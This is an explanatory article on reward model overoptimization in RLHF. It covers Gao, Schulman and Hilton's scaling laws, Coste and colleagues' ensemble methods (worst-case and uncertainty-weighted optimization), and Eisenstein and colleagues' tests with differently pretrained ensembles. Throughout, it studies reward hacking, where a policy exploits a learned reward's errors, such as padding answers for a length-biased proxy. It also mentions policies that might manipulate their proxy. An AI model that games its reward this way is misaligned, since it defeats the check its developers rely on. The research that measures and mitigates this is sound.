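# Thomas Coste's paper on reward model ensembles, and the research before and after it

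## How Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the overoptimization of learned rewards

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Thomas Coste, Usman Anwar, Robert Kirk and David Krueger, appeared in October 2023 and at the ICLR conference in 2024. It addresses a weakness in the standard way of fitting language models to human preferences. Developers train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then optimize a second model to score well on those predictions. Past some point, the predicted score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Coste and colleagues scored answers with several models instead of one, lowered the score when those models disagreed, and largely prevented the decline in their experiments. Researchers still refer to the paper in work on reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate*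 (2026) cites it, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) addresses the narrower question of when averaging several evaluators helps. Coste's experiments build on a measurement that Gao, Schulman and Hilton made in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study at OpenAI.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model, called the policy, that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. The policy writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, usually another language model with a layer that outputs a single number in place of the one that predicts words. The reward model then scores the policy's answers during training, because people could not read them all.

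The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of two raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

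Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use the reward model's scores. It draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy further. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF, used both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, changes the policy itself. The policy generates a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and a small update to the policy's parameters makes the high-scoring answers more probable. After thousands of updates, the policy can be very different from the original.

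The KL divergence measures that distance. It is the average, over the optimized policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under that policy and its probability under the initial policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, if a rule accepts only the top 1 percent of the initial policy's answers, each accepted answer becomes 100 times as probable as before, so the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. Developers often subtract a multiple of this log ratio, called a KL penalty, from the reward, so that drifting far from the initial policy lowers the reward.

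For best-of-n the divergence has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Coste and colleagues went up to n = 12,500, where log n is 9.43 and the fraction is almost exactly 1, which gives about 8.4 nats. Each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. Reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which earlier papers had assumed was exact, is an upper bound. If a model has only two possible outputs, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is close to the true divergence when the n samples are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, which is a fair assumption for paragraphs of text but a poor one for one-word replies.

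### A gold model in place of people

Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls. Measuring it requires the true score at every step, which would be very expensive to get from human judges. Gao and colleagues therefore used the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true scores. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project for training GPT-3 to follow instructions.

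Gao, Schulman and Hilton had a policy write pairs of answers to a broad mix of instructions, and always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time and scored the results with the gold model. To make scores comparable, they shifted each reward model's scale so that the initial policy averaged zero, and set the variance of the gold scores to one.

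The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", from the paper's appendix, shows the kind of errors the proxy makes. With n = 10 and a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-n picks "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it picks a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000 it picks a pothole, and the gold score rises back to 0.55. Results on single questions are this erratic, and the pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

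### Two laws for the rise and fall

On average the gold score rises and then falls. Writing d for √KL, the authors fitted one formula to each method:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, α governs the early climb, and β governs how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by testing candidates against their data rather than deriving them from a theory. However, they chose the best-of-n law after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They note that the reinforcement learning law probably fails near the starting point because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

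Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n the condition is α − 2βd = 0, so the peak lies at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the condition is α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

The table works through both laws with invented coefficients.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
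|---|---|---|
| Invented coefficients | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 1, β = 0.4 |
| Distance d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.48 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 nats | about 20 nats |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL at which the gold score is back to zero | 25 nats | about 148 nats |

In the best-of-n column, the gold score peaks at about 1,400 samples. At 12,500 samples, d is 2.9 and the gold score has fallen to 1.22, so nine times the computation produces a slightly worse answer. The proxy score is still rising at that point, so the decline can't be detected from it alone.

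The decline was less severe with larger proxies. With the policy and the data held fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the size of the proxy, and β shrank as the proxy grew. In the example above, halving β would double both the distance to the peak and the score there. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on proxy size, and the change in β alone accounted for the differences between sizes.

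Training on more comparisons also helped, although the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold score than one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much higher score. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

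PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for a given gain, so 10 nats does not represent the same amount of optimization in both methods. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL.

Adding a KL penalty, the standard safeguard, did not change the curve of gold score against KL distance. The run followed the same curve as one without a penalty but stopped earlier on it, an effect Gao and colleagues compare to early stopping. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the algorithm's settings, most of which they left at their defaults, and it is one of the less secure results in the paper.

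### Why the true score falls

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy that divides the law into four mechanisms, and they explain their curves mostly with two of them.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone: height goes with ability, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidates are on average less good than their height suggests. In the same way, suppose that the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score s, the expected gold score is

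s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the gold score and the noise have equal variances, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1, and an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. The noise makes the proxy too optimistic, which can explain why the gold score rises less than the proxy score. But it cannot make the gold score fall, because a higher proxy score always goes with a higher expected gold score.

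Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the policy towards answers unlike those in the training data, where the relation between proxy and truth no longer holds. Suppose that the longer answer is always the better one in the training comparisons. The proxy then scores longer answers higher without limit, and an optimized policy keeps lengthening its answers after length has stopped helping. Since the gold score fell, and plain noise could not make it fall, Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the decline, and most of the β term, to extremal Goodhart. They assign the regressional part to α. On this interpretation, β is smaller for larger proxies because they stay accurate further from their training data.

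The argument works by elimination, and its premise has an exception. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that noise alone can wipe out the gains if its distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Selecting for a very high proxy score then mostly picks outputs with enormous errors, and the expected true value falls back to that of the initial policy, in some cases despite a KL penalty. The scores of the two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed, which favours the extremal explanation, though two models are a small sample and neither was one of Gao's. No experiment in the 2022 paper separates the two mechanisms directly.

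The remaining mechanisms play a small part. In the causal kind, the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, and the authors expected the result to look like the regressional kind. In the adversarial kind, the policy manipulates the proxy. The authors considered their models too weak to do this and cautioned against extrapolating the laws to models strong enough to do so.

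### What the gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of human judges, and they warn that results from this synthetic setup might not carry over to real RLHF because reward models correlate substantially with one another. Their gold model and their proxies were all GPT-3 models trained in similar ways. When the gold model and a proxy make the same mistake, the experiment does not detect it, so the proxy can look more reliable than it would to human judges. The warning applies equally to ensembles, whose members can agree on a wrong score, and later work found failures that every member shares. The setup also leaves out any gap between the choices people record and what they want.

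### Measurements since 2022

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that have no separate reward model. The best known of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. Runs with a large budget often peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data. Quality declined less with IPO, one of the three methods, and at the largest model size it declined little or not at all.

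They attribute this to the finite set of comparisons. If the data compare only answers A and B, the training objective does not determine how much probability should go to an answer C that no one compared, and training can shift probability there. Gao's reinforcement learning law fitted the GPT-4 win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The hump is therefore a more robust finding than the exact formula.

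*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from written grading criteria. In a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. Optimizing an inaccurate proxy does not always cause such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, which scores every answer wrongly but does no harm because it still ranks them correctly. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimization selects.

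The missing rule for data came in September 2026 from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they found, the achievable gain grows like

√min(log M, K).

In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers admissible. A policy that moves at most K nats in KL divergence can then gain at most σ√(2K). Best-of-n sampling with a perfect judge illustrates this limit, because the best of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and log n is roughly the KL divergence. The data also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which on average at most 2pM are admissible for a given prompt, and the comparisons carry no information about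 any other answers. Even perfect use of the data therefore gains no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Once K passes about log(pM), increasing it further adds risk and almost no benefit.

To test the effect of the amount of data, they used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they took the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. A curve in √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in these peaks, and about 95 to 96 percent when they added noise to the labels. For the smallest proxies a plain log M fit about as well, so the evidence for the square root comes from the larger ones. On this curve the gains from more data are small, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40 percent. The tests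 used no human labels and trained no policy, and only selected and reweighted sampled answers.

The upper bound holds however one fits the proxy, because Aouad and colleagues allow the policy to use the comparisons in any way. Five reward models trained on the same M comparisons are therefore subject to the same bound as one. Within this theoretical model, an ensemble can recover gains that a single proxy's errors would have wasted, but it cannot add information that the comparisons lack. But real reward models start from pretrained language models and can judge answers that no one has compared, which the assumption of independent rewards rules out.

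## What Coste and colleagues tested and found

Before the ICLR publication, Coste and colleagues presented their paper at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on foundation models for decision making. Coste, Anwar and Krueger were at the University of Cambridge, and Kirk was at University College London. They wanted an alternative to the larger proxies that did better in Gao's study, because those need larger pretrained language models, which are expensive to make. Training several copies of a small reward model costs much less. Researchers in other parts of machine learning already used disagreement among such copies as a sign that a prediction was unreliable.

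### The models and the data

The experiments follow Gao's design but use open models. The policy is the 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. Coste and colleagues made the proxies from Pythia models with 14 million, 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Replacing the output layer with one that produces a score reduced these to 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Most of the results come from the 44-million-parameter proxy, which is about a thirtieth of the policy's size. The gold model is a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. It comes from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating RLHF.

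Coste and colleagues first trained the policy and the proxies on 10,000 example answers. The policy then wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs, as in Gao's study. They kept these labels in one version of the data and flipped 25 percent of them in the other, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75 percent of the time. Gao's study had no such noise. Flipping a fixed share of labels only roughly imitates human disagreement, since it affects easy comparisons as often as close ones, and people presumably disagree more about the close ones.

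The standard ensemble has five proxies. All five start from the same pretrained model and are trained on the same comparisons, including those with wrong labels. They differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. This is called a finetune ensemble. Coste and colleagues decided against giving each member its own share of the data, which would have made the members more varied, because a reward model trained on less data is less accurate.

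Changing only the random seed affected whether a proxy overoptimized. Among the 44-million-parameter proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the worst validation loss (its error on held-back comparisons) did not overoptimize, while others with better losses did. A developer could not have used validation loss to pick out the safe one, which is a good argument for using all of them.

### Three ways to combine the scores

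For a prompt q and an answer a, let R₁ to R_k be the scores from the k ensemble members. The paper compares three ways of combining them into one reward.

Mean optimization: R(q, a) = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ(q, a)

Worst-case optimization (WCO): R(q, a) = the lowest of the Rᵢ(q, a)

Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO): R(q, a) = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Take two answers and λ = 0.5:

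| | Scores of the five members | Mean | Variance | WCO | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.004 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Answer B | 4.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.964 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

One member rates B far higher than the other members do. This gives B the higher mean score, so a policy trained on the mean would learn to write more answers like it. A scores higher under both WCO and UWO.

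WCO uses the lowest score in the ensemble, so if at least one member does not overestimate an answer, neither does WCO, and the policy gains nothing from the other members' mistake. That member can differ from answer to answer. This protection fails when all the members overestimate the same answer, and *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports several kinds of reward hacking that persist for this reason.

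UWO works differently because variance measures disagreement in either direction. Suppose four members give an answer 2.0 and one gives it −1.0. The mean is 1.4, but UWO lowers it to 0.68 and WCO to −1.0, so both methods would now choose answer A instead. If the low score was wrong, they would have rejected a good answer. Coste and colleagues acknowledge this drawback for WCO, which they describe as highly conservative.

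How much each rule lowers the score depends on how far the ensemble members disagree. If two members' scores are 2δ apart, WCO subtracts δ from the mean and UWO subtracts λδ². At λ = 0.5, UWO subtracts less than WCO when the scores are less than 4 points apart, and more when they are further apart. Unlike WCO, UWO has a setting to tune, λ, and its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, which has the same effect on the ranking as doubling λ.

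### Whether the members share a scale

The arbitrary zero point of a reward model matters more in an ensemble than when the model is used alone. Subtracting 4 from every score that the first member gives in the example above changes its scores for A and B to −3.0 and 0.0, but does not change its predictions about which answer people prefer. The mean is still higher for B by 0.2. But WCO now ranks B higher too, with 0.0 for B and −3.0 for A, because it uses only the lowest score, which now always comes from the first member. UWO also switches to B, with 0.38 for B and −1.08 for A.

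Both conservative rules therefore depend on the members' scores being on a common scale. Shifting each member's scores so that the initial policy's answers average zero would help, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did with their reward models. Coste and colleagues don't describe this step for the ensemble in their paper, and it isn't in the instructions for their released code, *llm optimization*, so a reader of the two can't tell whether the experiments included it. Members that start from the same pretrained model and train on the same data probably end up with similar zero points, and an offset as large as 4 would be surprising. But anyone who combines reward models from different sources can't rely on their zero points being similar.

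### Best-of-n

The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, which took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for 1,000 prompts. To avoid generating new answers for every n, Coste and colleagues sampled one large pool of answers per prompt, sorted it by proxy score, and calculated how often each answer would have the highest proxy score in a random draw of n. For example, a pool of four answers has six possible pairs when n = 2. The top answer ranks highest in three of them, the second in two and the third in one. The gold score for n = 2 is the average of the answers' gold scores, weighted by how often each ranks highest.

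The pool in *llm optimization* holds 12,600 answers per prompt, so a sample of n = 12,500 includes the answer with the highest proxy score 99 percent of the time. The right-hand end of each curve therefore depends almost entirely on one answer per prompt, though averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces the noise.

With the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three ensemble methods beat the average single reward model. Their final gold scores were up to about 30 percent higher with clean labels and up to about 75 percent higher with noisy ones. Coste and colleagues give a more cautious figure of "up to 70%" in their abstract. WCO and UWO showed no overoptimization with either kind of label, but the mean did overoptimize with noisy labels.

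The result with clean labels is weaker evidence that ensembles prevent overoptimization than it appears. When Coste and colleagues reproduced Gao's curves, they used noisy labels because overoptimization was otherwise hard to observe with the number of samples they could use. With clean labels there was little decline for an ensemble to prevent, so the 30 percent improvement is mainly a gain in quality.

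Percentage changes in reward scores also need care, because they depend on where the scale has its zero. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is 75 percent, but if every score were one point higher, the same rise would be 21 percent. Win rates avoid this problem. For each prompt, Coste and colleagues compared the gold score of the ensemble's answer with that of a single model's answer, then averaged the win rates over the five single models. A win rate of 50 percent would mean no difference.

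| Win rate against single reward models (percent) | Mean | WCO | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 44M proxies, clean labels | 54.9 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| Best-of-n, 44M proxies, 25% noise | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| Best-of-n, 7M proxies, 25% noise | 57.7 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| Best-of-n, 1.3B proxies, 25% noise | 72.3 | 71.2 | 73.8 |
| PPO, 44M proxies, clean labels | 58.1 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| PPO, 44M proxies, 25% noise | 60.2 | 62.2 | 63.0 |
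| PPO, 7M proxies, 25% noise | 50.8 | 57.9 | 59.0 |
| PPO, 1.3B proxies, 25% noise | 56.2 | 62.9 | 63.1 |

For the 44-million-parameter proxies, the conservative methods win 57 to 63 percent of the time, which sounds much smaller than a 75 percent gain. If the differences in gold score were normally distributed, a 58 percent win rate would correspond to an average lead of only a fifth of a standard deviation. Both figures can be right, because a single model that picks terrible answers to a few prompts has a much lower average score but loses very few extra comparisons. The ensemble is meant to avoid such answers.

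Measured by win rate, most of the ensemble's benefit in best-of-n comes from averaging five models, which removes some of their individual errors. WCO and UWO also penalize disagreement among the models. With noisy labels, the plain mean of the 44-million-parameter proxies wins 57.8 percent of comparisons, and WCO and UWO add half a point or less, well within the spread of about one point across the five single models. With the largest proxies, the mean does slightly better than WCO.

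### PPO

Conservatism matters more in PPO than in best-of-n. The difference is clearest with the smallest proxies, where the mean wins only 50.8 percent of comparisons against single models, while WCO wins 57.9 percent and UWO 59.0 percent. A likely reason is that best-of-n can only choose among answers that the initial policy wrote, whereas PPO can lead the policy to kinds of answers that the initial policy would almost never produce. If a single ensemble member overrates such answers, PPO has thousands of steps to find them.

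Each PPO run in the main experiments lasted 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization and ended with higher gold scores than the other methods, but their scores still declined somewhat. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed this decline without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to avoid the decline, which considerably lowered its final score. At a KL divergence of 150 nats, where the plots usually end, a coefficient of 0.01 subtracts 1.5 points from the average reward and a coefficient of 0.2 subtracts 30.

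This fits Gao's finding that the penalty only stops a run earlier on the same curve. With a single reward model, a penalty strong enough to prevent the decline also prevents much of the improvement. The ensemble seems to change the curve by making the decline gentler, so a weak penalty is enough to prevent it.

Coste and colleagues looked for the penalty that gave each method its best final gold score under noise. It was 0.01 for WCO, UWO and the single models, and 0.1 for the mean. With 0.01, the single models' scores fell from their peak but still ended higher than with 0.2. For a single model, the penalty that prevented overoptimization was therefore not the one that gave the best answers. Coste and colleagues used a gold model to choose these penalties. A developer without one would have to guess, but a bad guess would do less harm with WCO or UWO, which matched or beat the single models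 at every penalty tested.

The distances in these PPO plots are less exact than those for best-of-n. Coste and colleagues estimated the KL divergence as half the average squared log ratio between the two policies' probabilities. This estimate fluctuates less than the average log ratio and can't be negative, but it is accurate only while the policies are close together.

### Disagreement during training

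If UWO works for the reason its designers give, training on the ensemble's mean reward should make the policy drift towards answers on which the members disagree, while training with UWO should not. Coste and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the variance among the 44-million-parameter proxy reward models during PPO. With clean labels, the variance started low and almost tripled under mean optimization, but rose only a little under UWO. With noisy labels, it started much higher, then grew about 2.5 times under mean optimization and only about 20 percent under UWO with λ = 0.1. A KL penalty of 0.01 lowered the final variance slightly.

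The rise in variance under mean optimization is more informative than the low variance under UWO, which is less surprising because UWO penalizes variance directly. Mean optimization doesn't reward disagreement between ensemble members, so the disagreement must have grown because the policy followed high scores that only some members gave.

### How far the results depend on the settings

Coste and colleagues varied each of the choices that an ensemble introduces, including the number of members. Going from three members to four gave a noticeable improvement. Four and five members performed about equally well in most cases, so the researchers expect little from larger ensembles. That is plausible when members differ only in their seed, because they share a pretrained model and a data set, and additional members soon give much the same scores as the existing ones.

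Most reasonable values of λ worked well. Coste and colleagues used 0.5 for best-of-n, and the PPO example in *llm optimization* uses 0.1. This is an experimental finding and doesn't follow from the formula. In the example with answers A and B, UWO prefers A only if λ is above about 0.102, so at 0.1 it would still narrowly choose B. In PPO, however, an answer like B doesn't have to lose every comparison, as long as the reward stops growing as the members' disagreement grows.

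Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score, as Gao had found, and ensembles improved it further. Ensembles helped even with 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, which are nearly as large as the policy. The policy improved more slowly against these large proxies, so Coste and colleagues also ran PPO for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000, and the ensembles' advantage was clearer in the longer run. The ensembles also kept their advantage when the share of wrong labels was raised to 35 percent, with a KL penalty of 0.01.

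The sample answers show that a policy with a higher gold score can still get facts wrong. One prompt asks for the airport closest to Seattle. After PPO against a single reward model, the policy names Seattle-Tacoma and then keeps repeating that it is a major hub for flights. Coste and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the proxy rewards length regardless of content. The policies trained with WCO and UWO give shorter answers without the repetition, and the researchers call these results strong. But the WCO answer puts the airport 43 miles away and the UWO answer puts it 70 miles east of the city, when it is about a dozen miles south. The ensemble removed a symptom of overoptimization but could not supply knowledge that the 1.4-billion-parameter policy lacked.

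### Limits, and the claim about unlimited optimization

Coste and colleagues name two main limits. They used one data set and small models, and they call for replications with other data and larger language models. They also trained the reward models once, before optimization began, and never updated them. Some developers instead collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them, which corrects it on the answers the policy has started to produce. The paper leaves open whether an ensemble would add as much in that setting.

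In an appendix, Coste and colleagues extended PPO to 10,000 steps with the 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, noisy labels and a KL penalty of 0.01, and the ensemble methods' scores remained stable. They conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, and that performance seems to stay close to its best "no matter how far the model is optimized".

The experiment supports a narrower claim, because training for more steps under a KL penalty doesn't necessarily mean more optimization. Once a further gain in reward no longer outweighs the added penalty, more training should change the policy little, whether it runs for 3,000 steps or 10,000. WCO and UWO showed some overoptimization in the runs without a penalty. A stronger test would lower or remove the penalty and measure the gold score at much larger KL distances from the initial policy.

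## The test on human preference data by Eisenstein and colleagues

In December 2023, two months after Coste's paper, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues at Google published *Helping or Herding?*, a test of reward model ensembles. They trained most of their reward models on comparisons made by people, whereas Coste and colleagues had used a gold model's labels. They also built ensembles from separately pretrained language models and looked for specific faults in the optimized answers. They concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

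### An earlier negative result

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) had already given a reason to doubt finetune ensembles, whose members all start from one pretrained model. It used such ensembles to choose which comparisons people should label, because a label ought to be especially informative when the members disagree about the comparison. Reward models trained on 4,096 summary comparisons chosen this way, one from each random batch of 16, were no more accurate than those trained on the same number chosen at random.

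To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model trained on the full data set, so that they knew the correct probability for every comparison. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error rose only from 0.25 with 3 members to a maximum of 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13 percent of the variation in error. Training each member on its own random half of the comparisons made no significant difference, which lends some support to Coste's decision to train every member on all the data.

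Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several models. They tested one task, summarization, and did not optimize a policy against the ensemble, so their result doesn't directly contradict Coste's.

### Twenty-five reward models per task and size

Eisenstein and colleagues tried the suggestion by pretraining T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The five runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Five reward models from the same pretraining run make a finetune ensemble like Coste's, and five from different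 pretraining runs make a pretrain ensemble.

Two of the three tasks use human comparisons. In TL;DR the policy summarizes Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness it writes a digital assistant's next reply in a conversation. The third task, XSum/NLI, rewards summaries that are factually consistent with the source. Its reward models learned from labelled examples of whether one text follows from another, so they score one summary at a time.

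The researchers used two larger models to evaluate the results. One was T5-XXL, fine-tuned on the same data as the reward models and more accurate than any of them. Because it might share their errors, the researchers also prompted PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model that had not been trained on the reward data, to choose between an optimized answer and one from the initial policy. They presented each pair in both orders, sampled eight choices per order and took the majority. This took a lot of compute, so they did it only for the XL reward models. No people rated the optimized answers, so the evaluation is still partly exposed to the problem Gao, Schulman and Hilton described, that reward models correlate with one another.

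### Equally accurate models make different choices

On held-out comparisons, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate. The XL models for TL;DR had an average accuracy of 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed 55 to 61 percent of the time, across all sizes and both comparison tasks. Models from the same pretraining run disagreed 30 to 45 percent of the time. Two random picks would differ 94 percent of the time.

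Some of these differences could be between answers of nearly equal quality, but the scores show that the models also made real errors. When an XL model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose by 2.21 points over a random summary. The gain was 1.96 points when models with the same pretraining scored the summaries, and 1.68 when models with other pretrainings did. A finetune ensemble can therefore correct only part of the overestimate. The remaining 0.28 points come from errors that its members share with each other but not with models that had a different pretraining.

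The researchers call this underspecification because the training data do not determine how a model scores unfamiliar answers. An earlier workshop paper by Eisenstein et al., *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, had reported that even best-of-n favours answers on which reward models are more likely to disagree. Reward models also agreed less about how to rank the policy's answers as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

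### What the ensembles gained

The table gives best-of-n results when the ensemble uses the mean score. A win means that T5-XXL scored the chosen answer above one from the initial policy. Coste's win rates compare ensembles with single reward models, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

| Win rate against the initial policy (percent) | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
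|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base, n = 64 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| TL;DR, large, n = 64 | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| TL;DR, XL, n = 64 | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpfulness, base, n = 32 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpfulness, large, n = 32 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpfulness, XL, n = 32 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

At the largest size on TL;DR, the finetune ensemble has about a seventh fewer losses than a single model, and the pretrain ensemble has about a third fewer. PaLM 2 also rated single models significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Its ratings were significantly higher for pretrain ensembles than for finetune ensembles on TL;DR, but not on Helpfulness.

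This improvement takes a lot of compute, because each model in a pretrain ensemble has to be pretrained separately. On TL;DR, such an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models does about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model, which has a similar total number of parameters. Coste argued for ensembles because fine-tuning copies of an existing pretrained model takes little compute, and a pretrain ensemble loses that advantage. But Google released all 15 pretrained models, so other researchers can build pretrain ensembles at these sizes without repeating the pretraining.

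Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, the minimum (Coste's WCO) and the mean minus the standard deviation, which is similar to UWO. The minimum did worse than the other rules overall. With XL pretrain ensembles, its win rate was 88.3 percent on TL;DR, against 90.0 for the mean, and 79.2 percent on Helpfulness, against 81.6. It slightly beat the mean at the smaller sizes on TL;DR, for example by 72.7 to 72.1 percent with base pretrain ensembles.

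This conflicts with Coste's results less than it seems. Most of Coste's reward models were smaller than T5-base, and with the largest ones, WCO also did worse than the mean in best-of-n. Coste found that conservative rules helped most clearly in reinforcement learning, but Eisenstein's tables of reinforcement learning results omit the minimum.

### Where reinforcement learning still overoptimized

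In the reinforcement learning experiments, the researchers trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each strength of KL penalty. The table shows the average T5-XXL score on TL;DR, again using the mean rule for ensembles. The penalty weakens from left to right.

| Reward model | Coefficient 0.1 | Coefficient 0.03 | Coefficient 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, single | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Base, finetune ensemble | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
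| Base, pretrain ensemble | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Large, single | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Large, finetune ensemble | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Large, pretrain ensemble | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| XL, single | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| XL, finetune ensemble | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| XL, pretrain ensemble | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

With T5-base reward models, every method overoptimized at the weakest penalty. The pretrain ensemble fell about a third as far from its best score as the single models did. Subtracting the standard deviation from the pretrain ensemble's mean did not prevent the decline, and the final score of −0.96 was slightly below that of the plain mean. The median of a finetune ensemble ended at −1.94, worse than a single model. On Helpfulness, T5-base pretrain ensembles also declined, from 1.75 to 1.22, when the penalty coefficient dropped from 0.05 to 0.025.

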